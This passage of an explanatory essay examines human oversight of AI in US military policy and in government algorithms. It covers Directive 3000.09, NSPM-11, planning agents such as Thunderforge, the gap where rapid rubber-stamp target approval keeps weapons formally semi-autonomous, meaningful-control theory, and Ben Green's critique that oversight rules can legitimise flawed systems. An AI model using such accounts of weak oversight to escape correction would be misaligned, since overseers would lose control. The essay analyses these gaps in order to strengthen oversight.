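The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces use it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that target equipment rather than people and defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

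The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, so a newer edition may have replaced the 2023 wording. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a rapid revision and ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

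*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop). A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future systems and the official described current practice. But the 2023 directive doesn't require that practice, so the department could change it without breaking the directive.

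Congress may set firmer limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved draft rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The House committee's version covers many of the same issues but leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will pass.

### Software that plans but doesn't fire

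In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI. Thunderforge uses AI agents to help military staff draft plans and test them in simulated wargames.

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only drafts plans therefore seems to fall outside it, even if a plan leads to an attack. However, the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, which counts a weapon together with the related equipment needed to use it. The answer may therefore change with the software's connections:

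| What the software does | Who selects the targets | Likely position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts several plans for officers to choose from | People, at a later stage | Outside, because it isn't a weapon system |
| Proposes targets, and an operator selects some for a missile to strike | The operator | The missile is covered; the software is covered if it counts as part of the same weapon system |
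| Sends targets directly to drones, which attack without further approval | The software | Software and drones together meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system |

Thunderforge, as the Defense Innovation Unit announced it, belongs in the first row. Software in the second row exposes a weakness in the directive. Suppose a program proposes 200 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each. Formally, an operator selected every target, so the weapons remain semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Such volumes are realistic, judging by the DASH experiments.

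*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, and that it should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs weapons. Its proposed definition covers any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention. That would confirm the third row of the table but leave the first two unchanged. Yet the paper also says that its definition would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. On that reading, even a program that plans fuel deliveries to a bomber base might need a weapons review. The narrower wording is easier to apply, but it doesn't cover a system that gives an officer three seconds to review each target.

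Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it, though this is accurate for AI outside a weapon system.

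Planning software still has to follow more general rules. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, including one that calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. But the memo isn't a formal instruction, according to the official who led a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

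The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which were meant to improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, which shows that a general principle can leave a project's own staff unsure about monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was only ten of more than 300, so the survey doesn't show how common these problems are.

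NSPM-11 requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the developer of a planning model discovered a dangerous fault, it could warn the military but couldn't switch the model off itself.

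### Responding to reasons

Other governments use different words for the control they want. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that British defence policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons.

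*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, "tracing", is that its actions can be traced to at least one person who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

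Suppose the ambulance system ranks calls only by how long each caller has waited. The service has a reason to put chest pain before a fall, but the ranking doesn't reflect that reason. The system therefore fails the tracking condition even if a tired controller accepts every ranking. An airbag can meet the condition without anyone approving its release, because it inflates in the crashes its designers intended it for.

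Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. The developer may understand the model but not know that the service uses it during floods. The controller knows about the floods but not that the model wasn't trained on flood calls. The manager who bought the system may know neither. Naming the manager as the responsible person doesn't solve this, because the condition also requires understanding. At least one of the three would need to learn what the others know and have enough authority to act on it.

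This account explains why a stop button alone is a poor measure of control, but it is hard to apply when the people involved have conflicting reasons. The service may want to save as many lives as possible, while residents of a remote village want an ambulance within a fixed time. Under the theory, the system should respond to the relevant reasons, but somebody still has to decide which ones are relevant and how much each counts.

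An evaluator can partly test tracking. She could add "the patient is unconscious" to the record of the fall and see whether the call moves up the ranking. She could also change the caller's accent, or some other detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the ranking stays the same. These tests check the system's behaviour without assuming that a controller will notice its mistakes.

### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

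For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look legitimate without fixing them.

In the ambulance example, critics might object that the system often ranks stroke patients too low. The service replies that a controller can override every ranking, and the purchase goes ahead. When a patient later dies after waiting too long, investigators ask why the controller didn't step in. The service has used the promise of oversight to defend buying a flawed system, and the blame has shifted to the controller, who had the least time to think.

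Some people who work with these rules share the concern. A speaker quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" that lets them stop worrying about AI.

This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a law that relies on oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain "despite the application of other requirements", and the Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. The criticism applies most to the article's treatment of automation bias, which requires awareness of the bias but no evidence that awareness changes what people do.

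One reply, which Green himself proposes, is to test oversight before deployment. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The ambulance service could plant errors in simulated shifts and count how many its controllers correct. Fifty planted errors would give only a rough estimate. If controllers corrected 45, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

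The test also has to count the correct rankings that controllers make wrong. Suppose the system misranks 100 out of 10,000 calls. If controllers fix 90% of the errors but also wrongly change 10% of the correct rankings, they correct 90 calls and make 990 wrong, or 11 for every call they correct. They would still do good overall if the errors they fixed were on average more than 11 times as serious as the ones they made. This is possible if most of the errors they fix are heart attacks ranked too low, and most of the errors they make only delay help for sprained ankles.

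The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators a basis for demanding such evidence, although the article doesn't describe a test. Directive 3000.09 is more explicit. Officials must verify, before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters use, that its interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This requirement doesn't apply to planning software outside the directive.

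The other reply is to make the institution responsible for oversight instead of the person at the screen. Green wants the public to be able to review an agency's case for an algorithm and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the system. After adoption, the ambulance service could have a separate team examine low-ranked calls every week and give that team the power to suspend the system. The team would have time to see patterns that a controller can't, such as ten strokes ranked too low in a month. It would find most of them too late to help those patients, so controllers would still need the power to override the ranking.

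Institutional oversight also needs staff. The Pentagon's division for responsible AI received permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026, according to KJZZ, it had filled three of those posts, and the Government Accountability Office thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.
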